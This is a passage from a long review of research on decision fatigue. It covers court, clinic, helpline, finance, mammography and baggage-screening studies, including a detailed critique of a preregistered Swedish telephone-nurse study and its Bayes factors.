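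This is one of the better designs among the clinical studies, because the booking procedure should make patients seen early and late in the day comparable. It still can't separate the effects of fatigue from those of time pressure, since a clinic that runs over leaves less time for the last patient. The right number of operations is also unknown. Orthopaedic surgeons often have several reasonable treatments to choose from, and the morning rate might have been too high.

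### Helplines and hospital wards

The strongest evidence that breaks matter comes from nurses on NHS 24, Scotland's medical telephone helpline. In *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019), Allan, Johnston and colleagues analysed 3,948 incoming calls to 150 nurses, each observed over two shifts, to see how often a nurse arranged for the caller to see another health professional within 12 hours. They considered this both the cautious choice and the easy one, since the nurse can pass on responsibility and needs to give less advice.

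The odds of this choice rose by 5.5% (interval 2.2% to 8.8%) with each further call since the last break. The modelled probability rose from 75.4% just after one break to 82.0% just before the next, about two hours later. Neither the number of calls since the start of the nurses' shift nor the hours worked made a difference. These results fit theories in which short rests restore a person, and fit poorly with any theory in which tiredness simply builds up until the evening.

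However, the way the helpline handled busy periods could also explain the extra referrals. When demand was high, urgent callers went straight through, and nurses rang the others back later. Allan and colleagues excluded the calls that nurses made, about a quarter of the total, because the nurses already knew that these were less urgent. The calls left in the data from busy periods were therefore more urgent than usual. Nurses also go longest in busy periods without a 15-minute gap, which the researchers counted as a break. The researchers adjusted for the hour of the day, which accounts for a regular evening rush but not an unexpected one. They had no information on what callers said, so they could not check how urgent the calls were or whether the extra referrals were unnecessary.

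In *Decision fatigue in the Emergency Department* (2020), Zheng and colleagues grouped two years of patients at a teaching hospital by how many hours into an eight-hour shift a doctor first saw them. Doctors' decisions about where patients should go next, such as admission to hospital, did not change over the shift. Later in the shift, doctors ordered fewer CT scans of the head and abdomen, and patients spent less time in the department. Zheng and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of fatigue, although fewer scans and shorter visits could also be interpreted as a drop in effort.

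Data from emergency departments in Niagara, Canada, give some support to a more favourable reading. According to Hilbert's summary of the study, doctors ordered less imaging as they saw more patients, whatever the hour, and the researchers described this as "tuning up". More imaging did not reduce the number of patients who came back within seven days, so it seems the skipped scans would have done little good. Hilbert points out that doctors nearing the end of a shift might also pick patients who need fewer tests. In that case neither fatigue nor tuning up explains the change.

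Fatigue might also build up over days. Hospital doctors often work a week at a stretch, and *Decision fatigue in hospital medicine* (Kruer, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) followed 43 of them for a total of 1,306 working days at two American hospitals. Nobody had established which errors reflect decision fatigue, so pharmacists, doctors and another clinician on the team chose five by discussion. These included ordering a head scan for confusion and prescribing drugs that counteract each other, such as a laxative with a drug for diarrhoea. At least one of the five errors occurred on 23% of days, and the odds rose by only 2% for each further day worked, with an interval from −4.5% to 9%.

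Each extra patient raised the odds of an event that day by 10.7% (interval 2.2% to 19.8%), and Kruer and colleagues suggest that heavy workloads may threaten the quality of care. But a doctor with more patients also has more opportunities for an event, even if each patient gets equally good care. Suppose every patient carries the same independent risk, and a doctor with 13 patients, the median, has an event on 23% of days. A fourteenth patient then raises the odds by about 9%. The observed increase is therefore close to what one would expect if doctors with many patients were no more fatigued than the others.

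A much larger set of clinical records comes from the Israeli army. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* covers just over two million clinic visits with 317 doctors between 2015 and 2019, and uses the hour of the visit as a proxy for fatigue. Doctors gave sick leave at 12.4% of visits that began between 8 and 9am and at 8.0% of those after 4pm. Referrals to an emergency department rose from 2.3% to 3.0%, with a dip after lunch. The study also included antibiotics for respiratory infections and spinal X-rays for back pain, because earlier work had linked both to fatigue, but neither showed a consistent trend. Antibiotic prescriptions fell slightly, from 9.7% of visits for respiratory infections to 8.8%, although fatigue was expected to raise them.

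The researchers nonetheless conclude that decision fatigue is a notable factor, but they had no data on how ill the patients were, and differences in illness could easily explain the changes. A soldier who wakes up with a fever probably goes to the clinic first thing, and sick leave is less useful to someone who arrives near the end of the working day. A soldier who comes at 4pm with something that can't wait until tomorrow may well need an emergency department. With two million visits, even small differences of this kind are statistically significant.

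In *Intensive care physicians' experiences of decision fatigue* (Schiessl, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), 19 doctors at a German university hospital described their shifts. Most reported mental or physical exhaustion, and many found a stream of small decisions, such as whether a patient may have a sip of water, more draining than a few major ones. They thought that decisions in emergencies suffered least, because they could rely on well-rehearsed routines, and that decisions involving a lot of extra work suffered most. Several admitted leaving these for the next shift. People can feel worn out and still decide well, so these interviews are better evidence about where to look for errors than about whether errors increase. The real-time study *Decision volume and temporal workload structure as dissociable correlates of fatigue* likewise examines how the volume of decisions relates to intensive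 care doctors' fatigue and mood, rather than whether their later decisions were wrong.

### Forecasts and loans

Financial records have an advantage over most court and clinic records, because the outcome eventually shows how good a decision was. For example, the error in an analyst's earnings forecast can be measured once the company reports its earnings. Hirshleifer and colleagues (2019), as summarised by Choudhury and Saravanan, studied 605,835 such forecasts and found that accuracy fell as an analyst issued more forecasts in a day. They also found that later forecasts were more often round numbers, closer to the consensus of other analysts, or repeats of the analyst's own previous figure. All three are ways of producing a forecast with little new thought.

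Rounding is a helpful measure because a tired analyst can round up or down, so it doesn't depend on a guess about which way a tired person will lean. The loss of accuracy is also closer to the common definition of decision fatigue than a change in the number of approvals. Investors seem to have noticed the loss, since share prices reacted less to forecasts that an analyst issued late in the sequence. This suggests that the later forecasts were less useful to investors, although those who discount a poor forecast lose less by it.

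Analysts, however, choose the order in which they work, and may start with the companies they know best or care most about. They also issue many forecasts on days when several companies release news at once, and then have less time for each. This order and the hurry would each make forecasts rounder and less accurate, even without fatigue. With more than 600,000 forecasts, a result can also be statistically significant but too small to matter much to any one investor.

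Baer and Schnall (2021) studied 26,501 requests from a bank's customers for easier loan repayment terms, using time of day as a proxy for decision fatigue. Approving a request took more thought than refusing it, and Schiessl and colleagues note that approvals declined around midday and in the late afternoon. Refusals lost the bank money because customers with easier terms were more likely to repay. Baer and Schnall estimated that the bank would have collected about $500,000 more over the month if its credit officers had made every decision as they did early in the morning.

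That estimate holds only if customers refused at midday were as likely to repay as similar customers approved at 9am. If the officers saw something discouraging in the midday applications that the bank's records don't contain, the bank could not have collected some of that money. The study is still more informative than an approval rate alone, because many banks might see a late fall in approvals as welcome caution, and only the repayment data suggest that it was a mistake.

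### When any direction counts as fatigue

The table below compares the clinical and court results. The d values use the same conversion as before and ignore the direction of the change. The early and late rates come from raw data in some studies and from a statistical model in others, so only large differences between the d values are meaningful.

| Decision | Early | Late | d | Change in later decisions |
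|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a defendant before trial | about 61% | about 55% | 0.14 | Harsher |
| Prescribing an antibiotic that the patient doesn't need | 30% | 35% | 0.13 | More generous |
| Ordering breast cancer screening | 64% | 48% | 0.37 | Less thorough |
| Scheduling an operation | 40% | 20% | 0.54 | More cautious, or more passive |
| Referring a helpline caller within 12 hours | 75% | 82% | 0.22 | More cautious |
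| Sending a soldier to an emergency department | 2.3% | 3.0% | 0.15 | More cautious |
| Giving a soldier sick leave | 12.4% | 8.0% | 0.27 | Less generous |

Apart from Shroff and Vamvourellis, who doubted it, the researchers attributed each of these changes to decision fatigue. Their explanation is always that tired people choose the easy option, but which option counts as easy varies. A doctor who gives in to a patient's wish for antibiotics is avoiding an argument. According to the Israeli researchers, a military doctor who refuses a soldier sick leave is also saving effort, by siding with the army. At one point they describe exemption rates "rising" later in the day as a burden on military readiness, although exemptions from duty fell from 7.8% to 5.6% of visits in their own data.

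Changes in scan ordering can also be read as either more or less fatigue. Kruer and colleagues counted a head scan for confusion as a possible sign of fatigue because they considered ordering one the cautious default. By that standard, the emergency doctors who ordered fewer head scans later in the shift were becoming less fatigued. If ordering a scan is instead treated as the effortful choice, as researchers do with cancer screening, the same doctors were becoming more fatigued.

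Each of these explanations may be true in its own setting. Sending a caller to another clinician, for example, is probably easier than advising them at length. But researchers usually decide which option is easier by argument, often after seeing the pattern in the data, as Andersson and colleagues complained about the field as a whole. They could measure this instead, as Danziger and colleagues tried to do by timing the parole rulings. A better method would be to ask a separate group of doctors which option takes less work before anyone opens the records.

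Records that show no average change aren't firm evidence against fatigue if people tire in different ways. Some of the intensive care doctors whom Schiessl and colleagues interviewed said that exhaustion made them more impulsive, while others said that they put decisions off. If half the doctors on a ward act faster when tired and half act slower, the average won't change. Researchers can test this possibility by checking whether each person drifts consistently in one direction over many shifts. But raising it only after finding no effect makes the theory impossible to refute.

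The best attempt to count the results is Maier and colleagues' 2025 systematic review of healthcare studies. They preregistered the review, screened 14,740 records and included 82 studies, 72 of them quantitative. They assessed the studies' quality with standard checklists. Of the tests of decision fatigue in the quantitative studies, 45% gave significant evidence for it, far more than the 5% expected by chance if nothing changed over a doctor's day.

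Something nearly always changes over a doctor's day, though, even if it is only the mix of patients. Suppose fatigue had no effect, but every clinic's case mix drifted in an arbitrary direction over the day. A large enough study would then always find a significant trend. Researchers who predicted its direction beforehand would be right about half the time, while a prediction made after seeing the results would always match. A figure of 45% could therefore reflect either a real effect that many studies were too small to detect, or no effect and many drifting case mixes. Counting significant results also gives a 5-point change in prescribing the same weight as a 20-point change in surgery.

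Part of the difficulty is that decision fatigue has no agreed definition, as another review, *Clinical decision fatigue* (2025), also found. Its abstract still opens by stating that decision fatigue can impair judgment, reduce diagnostic accuracy and increase medical errors, then adds that research on it is scarce.

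## A preregistered test with Swedish telephone nurses

In most of the court, clinic and bank studies, the mix of cases changes over the day, and researchers often decide what counts as fatigue after seeing the data. Andersson and colleagues designed their study of a Swedish medical advice line to avoid both problems. Two of the four researchers, Emil Persson and Gustav Tinghög, had co-written the earlier study in which surgeons scheduled fewer operations late in a shift, so they did not begin as sceptics.

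Nurses on the advice line rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone in person, on a five-level scale from 0 ("wait") to 4 ("immediately"). When a nurse becomes free, the system connects the first caller in the queue, and the nurse doesn't know beforehand who is calling or why. A typical shift of six to eight hours includes 21 calls, a half-hour lunch and one or two shorter breaks.

### Choosing the comparisons in advance

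The researchers first explored 203,100 calls from the autumns of 2019 and 2020, looking for places in the records where they could fairly compare tired and rested nurses. They found two and wrote exact rules for selecting the calls. The team got access to the records for the autumns of 2021 and 2022 only after the journal accepted the plan in May 2024.

The overlap test compares morning-shift and afternoon-shift nurses while both are at work, which under the selection rules meant weekdays between about 1.30 and 4pm. On average, the morning nurses had been at work for 6.5 hours and taken 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had been at work for just over half an hour and taken four. Both groups answered the same queue at the same time of day. Most nurses work both kinds of shift, so the two groups should contain similar people.

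The break test compares five calls before a break with five calls after it. The records don't mark breaks, so the researchers counted any gap of 8 to 40 minutes between calls as one. They used only busy stretches, with no more than five minutes between calls on either side of the break.

Based on rational inattention, Andersson and colleagues predicted that tired nurses would more often give their own usual rating for that type of call, and would give higher urgency ratings on average. They tested both predictions in both comparisons.

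Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File* shows how the predictions changed during review. One reviewer was Julia Allan, who led the Scottish helpline study. The draft she read had four predictions, one of which was that tired nurses would use both the highest and the lowest ratings more. Allan pointed out that nurses could not drift towards the extremes and towards their usual rating at once, unless the usual rating was itself extreme. She expected tired nurses to be somewhat more cautious than usual about moderate symptoms, but not to start sending ambulances. The team rewrote that prediction and turned two others, about the length of calls and how often nurses consulted someone else, into exploratory questions because both could be argued either way.

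So a researcher whose own study had found the effect helped define what would count as evidence for it. After seeing the results, she wrote that the data justified the conclusions.

### Small differences in both tests

The study covers 231,076 calls by 174 nurses, but its main tests use less than 6% of them. About 160,000 were incoming calls from patients, and about 144,000 of those ended with an urgency rating. The overlap rules left 9,648 rated calls for one test, and the break rules left 3,794 for the other. These exclusions were justified because most of the other calls offered no fair comparison between tired and rested nurses.

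The samples were still large enough to detect the effect size the researchers were aiming for, a d of 0.2, which is half the size of the effect in the surgeon study. In their simulations, the overlap test almost always detected an effect of that size, and the break test detected it about 90% of the time.

| Test | Prediction | Calls | Estimate | 95% interval | Published Bayes factor for no effect |
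|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | More use of the usual rating | 6,158 | Odds ratio 1.07 | 0.94 to 1.20 | 67 |
| Overlap | Higher urgency | 9,648 | d = 0.05 | −0.002 to 0.10 | 22 |
| Breaks | More use of the usual rating | 2,779 | Odds ratio 0.91 | 0.77 to 1.06 | 26 |
| Breaks | Higher urgency | 3,794 | d = −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 | 48 |

In the overlap test, both estimates are in the direction expected from fatigue, but they are small. An odds ratio of 1.07 means that a nurse who gives the usual rating to 50% of callers when fresh would give it to just under 52% after a day's work. The difference in urgency is 0.07 points on the scale, equivalent to rating one caller in 14 a level higher. In the break test, both estimates are in the opposite direction, with nurses slightly less cautious and less reliant on habit just before a break than just after it.

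The break test is the closer comparison with the Scottish study, because Allan and colleagues found a change only with time since the last break. But the calls it compares may differ less in tiredness than they seem to. The rules required at least five calls before the break. If a nurse had taken exactly five since the previous break, the calls on either side were equally far from a rest, so there was no difference to detect. With ten calls since the previous break, the Scottish rate of 5.5% per call would predict a d of about 0.15, well above the interval's upper limit of 0.02. How strongly the two studies conflict therefore depends on how many calls the nurses usually took between breaks.

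Neither exploratory analysis showed a clear sign of fatigue. Nurses consulted colleagues or outside experts about equally often in every condition. According to the supplement by Andersson and colleagues, calls were about 15 seconds shorter for the morning nurses than for the afternoon nurses, but about 16 seconds longer before a break than after it. The average call lasted 7.6 minutes, so these differences are 3% to 4%, in opposite directions.

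### The same records by time of day

Using time of day as a proxy for fatigue would have led to a different conclusion from the same records. Top urgency ratings rose between morning and midnight, with most of the rise by 6pm. By the conversion used for the other field studies, this rise is a d of about 0.24, close to the 0.22 for the Scottish helpline. High ratings also became more common as a nurse took more calls, at least during afternoon and night shifts.

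Based on the overlap test, fatigue is likely to explain little of this. Urgency rose by 0.18 points between the half hour starting at 1.30pm and the one starting at 3.30pm, whichever shift a nurse was on. At the same time of day, nurses who had worked six hours longer gave ratings only 0.07 points higher than their fresh colleagues. If six hours of work adds 0.07 points, two hours should add about 0.02. Almost all of the afternoon rise would then have another cause, most likely the change in callers, since different medical problems peak at different hours.

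Allan asked why the number of calls taken should also be misleading, since nurses start work at different times. The researchers replied that start times cluster in two or three blocks, so a nurse's twentieth call still tends to come late in the day. Allan also noted that changes in the mix of cases are a less convincing explanation for other results, such as hospital staff washing their hands less often as a shift goes on, because entering a ward calls for the same decision at any hour. The researchers agreed that the problem depends on the setting. The Swedish records show that time of day can produce a false pattern of fatigue, but each of the other studies still needs its own check.

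### How strong the evidence for no effect is

The journal's editors told the team that it could claim fatigue was absent only if it used Bayes factors or equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is too small to matter. Andersson and colleagues chose Bayes factors and reported that the data were at least 22 times more probable if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect. That figure depends heavily on how large an effect the analysis assumed fatigue might have.

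This assumption is called the prior. Here it is a bell curve centred on zero, and its standard deviation sets how large the effect could plausibly be. Bartoš and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A general approximation to nested Bayes factors with informed priors*, give a formula that needs only a published estimate b, its standard error s and the standard deviation of the prior, σ:

Bayes factor for no effect = √((σ² + s²) ÷ s²) × exp(−½ × [b² ÷ s² − b² ÷ (σ² + s²)])

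For urgency in the overlap test, b is 0.071 and s is 0.038. With the planned σ of 10, the square root is about 263 and the exponential about 0.17, so the Bayes factor is about 46. The published figure is about 43. (The 22 in the table is the one-sided version, for increases in urgency only.) With a σ of 0.2, the exponential hardly changes but the square root falls to 5.4, so the Bayes factor is 1.0 and the same data are no evidence either way.

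A σ of 10 is far too wide. The urgency scale runs from 0 to 4, so a shift can't exceed 4 points, but a bell curve with this σ puts 69% of its probability on larger shifts. The fatigue hypothesis does badly in the comparison because most of the shifts it was assumed to predict are impossible. A σ of 0.2 points corresponds to a d of 0.14, in line with the smaller effects in other field studies. If σ is instead 0.28 points, which corresponds to the d of 0.2 that the researchers set out to detect, the Bayes factor is still only 1.4.

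*Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) warns that vague priors can strongly favour the simpler hypothesis, which here is no effect. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) proves that any statistically significant result in a standard model can be made to favour either an effect or no effect, depending on the prior width chosen.

The next table gives one-sided Bayes factors for no effect, calculated from the published estimates with the same formula. Values below 1 favour fatigue. For the usual rating, σ is in log odds, where 0.2 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.22.

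| Test | Published | σ = 10 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, usual rating | 67 | 57 | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| Overlap, urgency | 22 | 24 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Breaks, usual rating | 26 | 256 | 26 | 5.3 |
| Breaks, urgency | 48 | 496 | 50 | 10 |

With the narrowest prior, the break tests still lean against fatigue, because their estimates are in the opposite direction to the one fatigue predicts. The overlap tests become uninformative, and the one on urgency slightly favours fatigue.

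The published figures for the overlap tests match the planned σ of 10, but those for the break tests match a σ of about 1, and the article does not explain the difference. This matters because the researchers had agreed to reject a prediction only if both of its Bayes factors favoured no effect by more than 5 to 1, and at least one by more than 10 to 1. With a σ of 1 throughout, the overlap test for urgency favours no effect by only 2.4 to 1, so the prediction about urgency could not have been rejected and the study's official verdict would have been "inconclusive". The researchers had also used a narrower prior when simulating how well the study would work. With that prior, the overlap test for urgency favours no effect by about 3 to 1, which is also too little to reject the prediction.

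A prior with a fixed σ of 10 also depends on the unit of measurement. Call length differed between the shifts by 15 seconds, a d of about 0.05. That is the same size as the difference in urgency, but the published Bayes factor for call length is 8 to 1 in favour of a difference. A σ of 10 seconds is a reasonable guess for call length. If the researchers had recorded calls in minutes, σ would have been 10 minutes, and the same formula would have given about 3.5 to 1 against a difference.

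### The largest effect the data allow

Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, point out that evidence that an effect is exactly zero differs from evidence that it is negligible. To show that an effect is negligible, researchers have to decide beforehand what size would be too small to matter, then check whether the data exclude anything larger. Andersson and colleagues in effect set such a threshold when they chose a d of 0.2, or an odds ratio of 1.5, as the smallest effect they wanted to detect reliably.

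The intervals are better evidence on this question than the Bayes factors. In the overlap test, the largest increase in urgency within the 95% interval is a d of 0.10, and the largest increase in use of the usual rating is an odds ratio of 1.20. Both are well under the researchers' thresholds. These limits also barely depend on the prior. Changing its σ from 10 to 0.2 lowers the upper limit for urgency only from 0.102 to 0.100.

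With an odds ratio of 1.20, a nurse who gives the usual rating to 50% of callers would come to give it to about 55%. A d of 0.10 would mean rating about one caller in seven a level higher. Changes of that size could matter to a service that takes hundreds of thousands of calls, but they are smaller than every effect in the earlier comparison of court and clinic records, where d ranged from 0.13 to 0.54. Those figures come from different decisions, so the Swedish study doesn't refute them directly, but it does show that six hours of demanding work need not change professional judgments that much. If the true change in the nurses' ratings was near the estimate of 0.05, though, neither this study nor most others could distinguish it from zero.

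### Correctness, software and breaks

Andersson and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their tests could detect only shifts in the nurses' overall tendencies. Suppose a tired nurse tells one caller with a serious problem to wait and sends another with a minor one to hospital. The two mistakes would cancel out in the average urgency rating. They would also make the nurse's ratings less habitual, the opposite of what the researchers were looking for. Both tests could therefore miss a decline in nurses' ability to tell serious problems from minor ones.

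The nurses also used software that guided them through each caller's symptoms. Allan raised this when she reviewed the results, because the similar system in Britain affects how much effort a call takes and how much its outcome can vary. The researchers confirmed that using the software was part of handling a call, but they had no data on how nurses used it and preferred not to guess at its effect. A prompt to ask about chest pain works as well at 3pm as at 8am, so the software may have protected callers from a decline that unaided nurses would have shown. It did not fully determine the ratings, since among nurses with more than 200 calls, the middle half gave the highest rating to between 11.5% and 19.5% of callers, although some of this variation is because certain nurses work mostly nights.

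The team did not ask the nurses how tired they were, because they worried that regular questions would shrink the sample and reveal the study's purpose. Some of the gaps they counted as breaks may have been paperwork, so Allan and her colleague Mona Maier persuaded them to lower the upper limit from 60 minutes to 40. In the overlap test, the morning nurses had presumably had lunch and perhaps a shorter break before the comparison began. The result therefore applies to fatigue that builds up despite normal breaks, and is only weak evidence about what would happen without them.

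Andersson and colleagues conclude that general worries about decision fatigue should have little influence on policy "in healthcare or elsewhere" without evidence from the particular setting. It is reasonable to ask for that evidence, but a study of one advice line can't show that fatigue is harmless in other jobs. The morning nurses had made about 26 urgency decisions in 6.5 hours, roughly one every 15 minutes, each about a new person with a different problem. The reviewer of 200 items works for about as long but makes nearly eight times as many decisions, probably about more similar material. The nurses' results are a good guide to that reviewer if hours of mental work cause the decline, but a poor one if the number or sameness of the decisions causes it.

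## Screening tasks where the right answer is known

Unlike the Swedish nurses' urgency ratings, some decisions have known right answers. A biopsy shows whether a woman has breast cancer, and airports plant images of guns and bombs among the X-rays of passengers' bags to test the staff who inspect them. In such jobs, researchers can check whether people get worse, better, or just faster over a long series of judgments.

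### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. Mackworth imitated their task with a clock-like dial whose hand moved in equal steps and occasionally jumped two steps. Air force observers watched it for two hours and missed more jumps after the first half hour, so he recommended limiting such watches to 30 minutes. Klein and Feltmate reproduce results from three laboratories with similar tasks. The share of signals detected fell from about 85% to 75% in the best group, and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two.

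The vigilance decrement is steep at first and then levels off. In most experiments the decline is complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. At two minutes an item, the performance of the reviewer of 200 items would stop falling by about item 15 and would be no worse on item 180 than on item 20. This pattern differs from the steady deterioration that decision fatigue implies.

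See and colleagues published the main meta-analysis in 1995, covering 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. They measured sensitivity rather than detections, and found that it fell by an average of 0.73 (median 0.55) between the first and last parts of a watch. These figures are not comparable with the Cohen's d values in earlier sections, because See and colleagues divided each fall by the variation left after removing stable differences between people. That variation is usually smaller than the ordinary standard deviation, which makes effects look larger. Sensitivity fell most when signals arrived quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory.

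Researchers have disputed since the 1960s whether people really lose sensitivity. In 2016, Thomson and colleagues attributed the apparent loss to the scarcity of false alarms in modern watching tasks, a problem Skinner and Giesbrecht also raise. They asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals and showed some participants lures, which were words for other animals. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers pooled all the responses. When they compared targets only with lures, which attracted enough false alarms to measure, only the criterion changed.

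Fraulini and colleagues replied that Thomson's group had ignored much of the older evidence. McCarley and Yamani then varied the strength of the signals so they could separate changes in sensitivity and criterion from lapses, in which a person misses even an obvious signal because their attention is elsewhere. They found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. When Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the same method to a larger dataset, lapses accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity. The title of a more recent conference abstract by Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, agrees with Thomson's position.

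The stricter criterion is the most consistent finding, while the loss of sensitivity depends more on the task and the method of analysis. For an employer, lapses are as bad as lost sensitivity, since the reviewer misses items that anyone paying attention would catch. But lapses suggest a different remedy, because the reviewer may still be able to detect those items when paying attention.

### Two hundred mammograms in a row

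In England, two readers separately examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. A third reader or a group settles any disagreement. If readers miss more cancers late in a batch, two readers who follow the same order will both be more likely to miss cancers in the same women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether having the second reader work in the opposite order would find more cancers. For a year, software at 46 screening centres randomly assigned batches to the same or the opposite order. The trial covered 1,194,147 women, 360 readers and 37,688 batches, with a median of 35 women in each batch.

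Reversing the order made no difference. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they worked in the same order; the interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Recall and disagreement rates were also almost identical. At most centres, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, which might have hidden an effect, but the result was the same at the 16 centres that concealed it.

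This was a test of a remedy, which could fail for other reasons even if readers do tire. The researchers therefore also ran an unplanned analysis of the first reader's decisions by position in the batch. The odds of finding a cancer were practically the same at the 40th case as at the first (odds ratio 0.99, interval 0.93 to 1.05). Over those 40 cases, the share of women the reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%.

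A batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes, but many readers go through several batches without stopping. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, a later analysis of the trial data, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) joined consecutive batches and treated any gap of at least 20 minutes as a break. They followed readers through the mammograms of up to 200 women, which took most readers more than two hours. They also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed from symptoms within three years of a clear result, since readers may have missed some of these.

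| Women examined since the last break | Share recalled | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 4.66% | 74 seconds |
| 100th | 3.69% | 61 seconds |
| 200th | 3.24% | 55 seconds |

As they went on, readers became about 25% faster and recalled about 30% fewer women, while their cancer detection rate did not reliably change. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the first and last recall rates would be about 28,400 recalls. Differences between the women can't explain the change, because in half of the trial the two readers saw the same women in opposite orders and both recalled fewer as they went on.

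Between the first 30 cases of the working day and cases 91 to 200, the share of healthy women recalled fell from 4.7% to 3.5%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe this as an improvement in accuracy, which it is if readers still find as many cancers. But the readers' d′ did not clearly change. They mainly adopted a stricter criterion for recall, which should also make them miss a few more cancers. If a reader caught 80% of cancers at the start of the day and d′ stayed the same, this shift would lower the catch rate to about 76%, so the reader would find about 5% fewer cancers.

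The English data are compatible with a loss of that size. The estimated odds of finding a cancer fell by 0.2% for every five women examined, with an interval from a fall of 0.6% to a rise of 0.08%. Over 100 women, this adds up to a fall of about 4%, and possibly as much as 11%. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found a statistically significant fall of 5% over the first 100 cases, along with 19% fewer false alarms. The two estimates are nearly the same, although Taylor-Phillips and colleagues contrast them. The main difference is that only the Norwegian interval excludes zero.

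In the Norwegian study, readers recalled about 50 fewer healthy women for each cancer they no longer found. This is a net loss only if one missed cancer does more harm than 50 needless recalls. The study also had weaker controls. Its researchers didn't know which cancers readers had missed, and they couldn't rule out that readers had put difficult cases aside for later.

The readers in both countries could also stop or take a break when they wanted, so the data on the 150th or 200th woman come mostly from occasions when the reader felt able to go on. The English researchers found the same pattern in sessions of every length, so it isn't caused by faster or stricter readers choosing longer sessions, but readers in sessions of any length could still stop when their concentration slipped. The results support letting experts choose the length of their sessions, as the researchers recommend, but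 they are weak evidence of what would happen if a manager made every reader do 200.

Accuracy may fall during longer working days. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of trainee radiologists who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. A senior colleague's final interpretation differed seriously from theirs in 2% of images read in the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. In another study, of 2.9 million examinations, serious discrepancies were more common in longer shifts, on busier days and later in the shift. Neither study controlled which patients came when, and a discrepancy is only a disagreement between doctors, so this is weaker evidence than the mammogram data. However, it covers longer stretches of work, and a doubling of serious discrepancies would matter to patients.

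### Airport baggage screeners

European rules require airport staff to stop inspecting X-ray images after 20 minutes and take a break or change tasks. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) write in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* that, according to an airport security expert, this limit is based on laboratory research on vigilance, not on studies of baggage screening. They got permission to let 22 screeners at one airport work for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others kept to sessions of about 20 minutes. The trial ran for four months and covered 436,512 images.

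Airports insert pictures of threats into the images of some real bags, and the screener immediately learns whether they caught or missed the planted item. Researchers can use these results to measure hit rates during ordinary work. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) used two years of such tests, with 642,035 planted threats and 1,482 screeners working sessions of up to 25 minutes. An earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez covered sessions of up to 30 minutes at another airport.

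The table compares hit rates early and late in a session. The figures for the first two studies are calculated from their published models, and "early" and "late" mean one standard deviation before and after the average time into a session. In a busy period, the number of images per minute is one standard deviation above average, and in a quiet period it is one standard deviation below.

| Study | Pace of work | Early | Late |
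|---|---|---|---|
| Buser and colleagues, sessions up to 60 minutes | Quiet | 87% | 88% |
| | Average | 87% | 85% |
| | Busy | 87% | 81% |
| Latscha and colleagues, sessions of about 20 minutes | Average | 87.2% | 86.6% |
| | Busy | 87.1% | 86.3% |
| Meuter and Lacherez, sessions up to 30 minutes | Above 5.4 images a minute | 94% | 87% |

The hit rate falls clearly only when screeners work fast. Meuter and Lacherez found no decline at slower speeds, and the 2-point decline at an average pace in the 60-minute sessions was not statistically significant. Even in busy periods, the decline within 20 minutes is tiny compared with the differences between screeners. In the model fitted by Latscha and colleagues, screeners one standard deviation above average catch about 92% of planted threats, and those one standard deviation below catch about 80%. An airport would gain far more from selecting and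 training its screeners well than from shortening sessions.

The role of pace is hard to interpret because Buser and colleagues calculated it from the number of images each screener had got through, which depends on how carefully the screener looks as well as on the queue. A screener who had begun to rush would therefore appear to have a heavy workload. Long queues probably do make screeners hurry, but some of the decline in performance during "busy" periods may be due to careless work rather than pressure.

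Screeners generally sped up during a session, as the mammogram readers did, and in the 60-minute trial they also sent fewer bags for a manual search. Latscha and colleagues found that screeners sped up mostly on the threats they missed, which suggests that they gave up the search sooner. Neither group of researchers could tell whether sensitivity fell, because the airports' systems did not record how many harmless bags the screeners wrongly rejected. In a laboratory study by Ghylin and colleagues, professional screeners worked through four one-hour blocks. Their hits, false alarms and response times were all lower after the first hour, which is the pattern expected from a stricter criterion for reporting a threat.

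Both airport teams explain their results with Rubinstein's theory that people protect their mental resources by spending less time on each search, without necessarily being aware of it. Like the opportunity-cost theories, it predicts that effort will fall before ability does. Depleted attention would more naturally make screeners slower and less accurate, but they got faster.

### Rare targets

Very few bags contain a bomb, and fewer than one woman in a hundred at a screening has cancer. Rare targets are easier to miss, even for someone who has just started work. In an abstract that Schneier reprinted in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, researchers who used simulated baggage report that when targets are rare, people shift their criterion for reporting a target, miss more of them, and decide faster that nothing is there. When 98% of the bags contained a target, the criterion shifted the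 other way and false alarms rose.

Some of these misses are slips. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct the response they had just made. This suggests that searchers used to answering "no" sometimes do so before they have finished processing what they saw. An undo button would be an inexpensive precaution in any job that involves long runs of the same answer.

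Showing people more targets also helps. *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*, from Carnegie Mellon University, describes a video surveillance simulation in which participants missed about 45% of threats when there were two in two hours, and 25% when there were 25. Airports plant fake threats partly for this reason.

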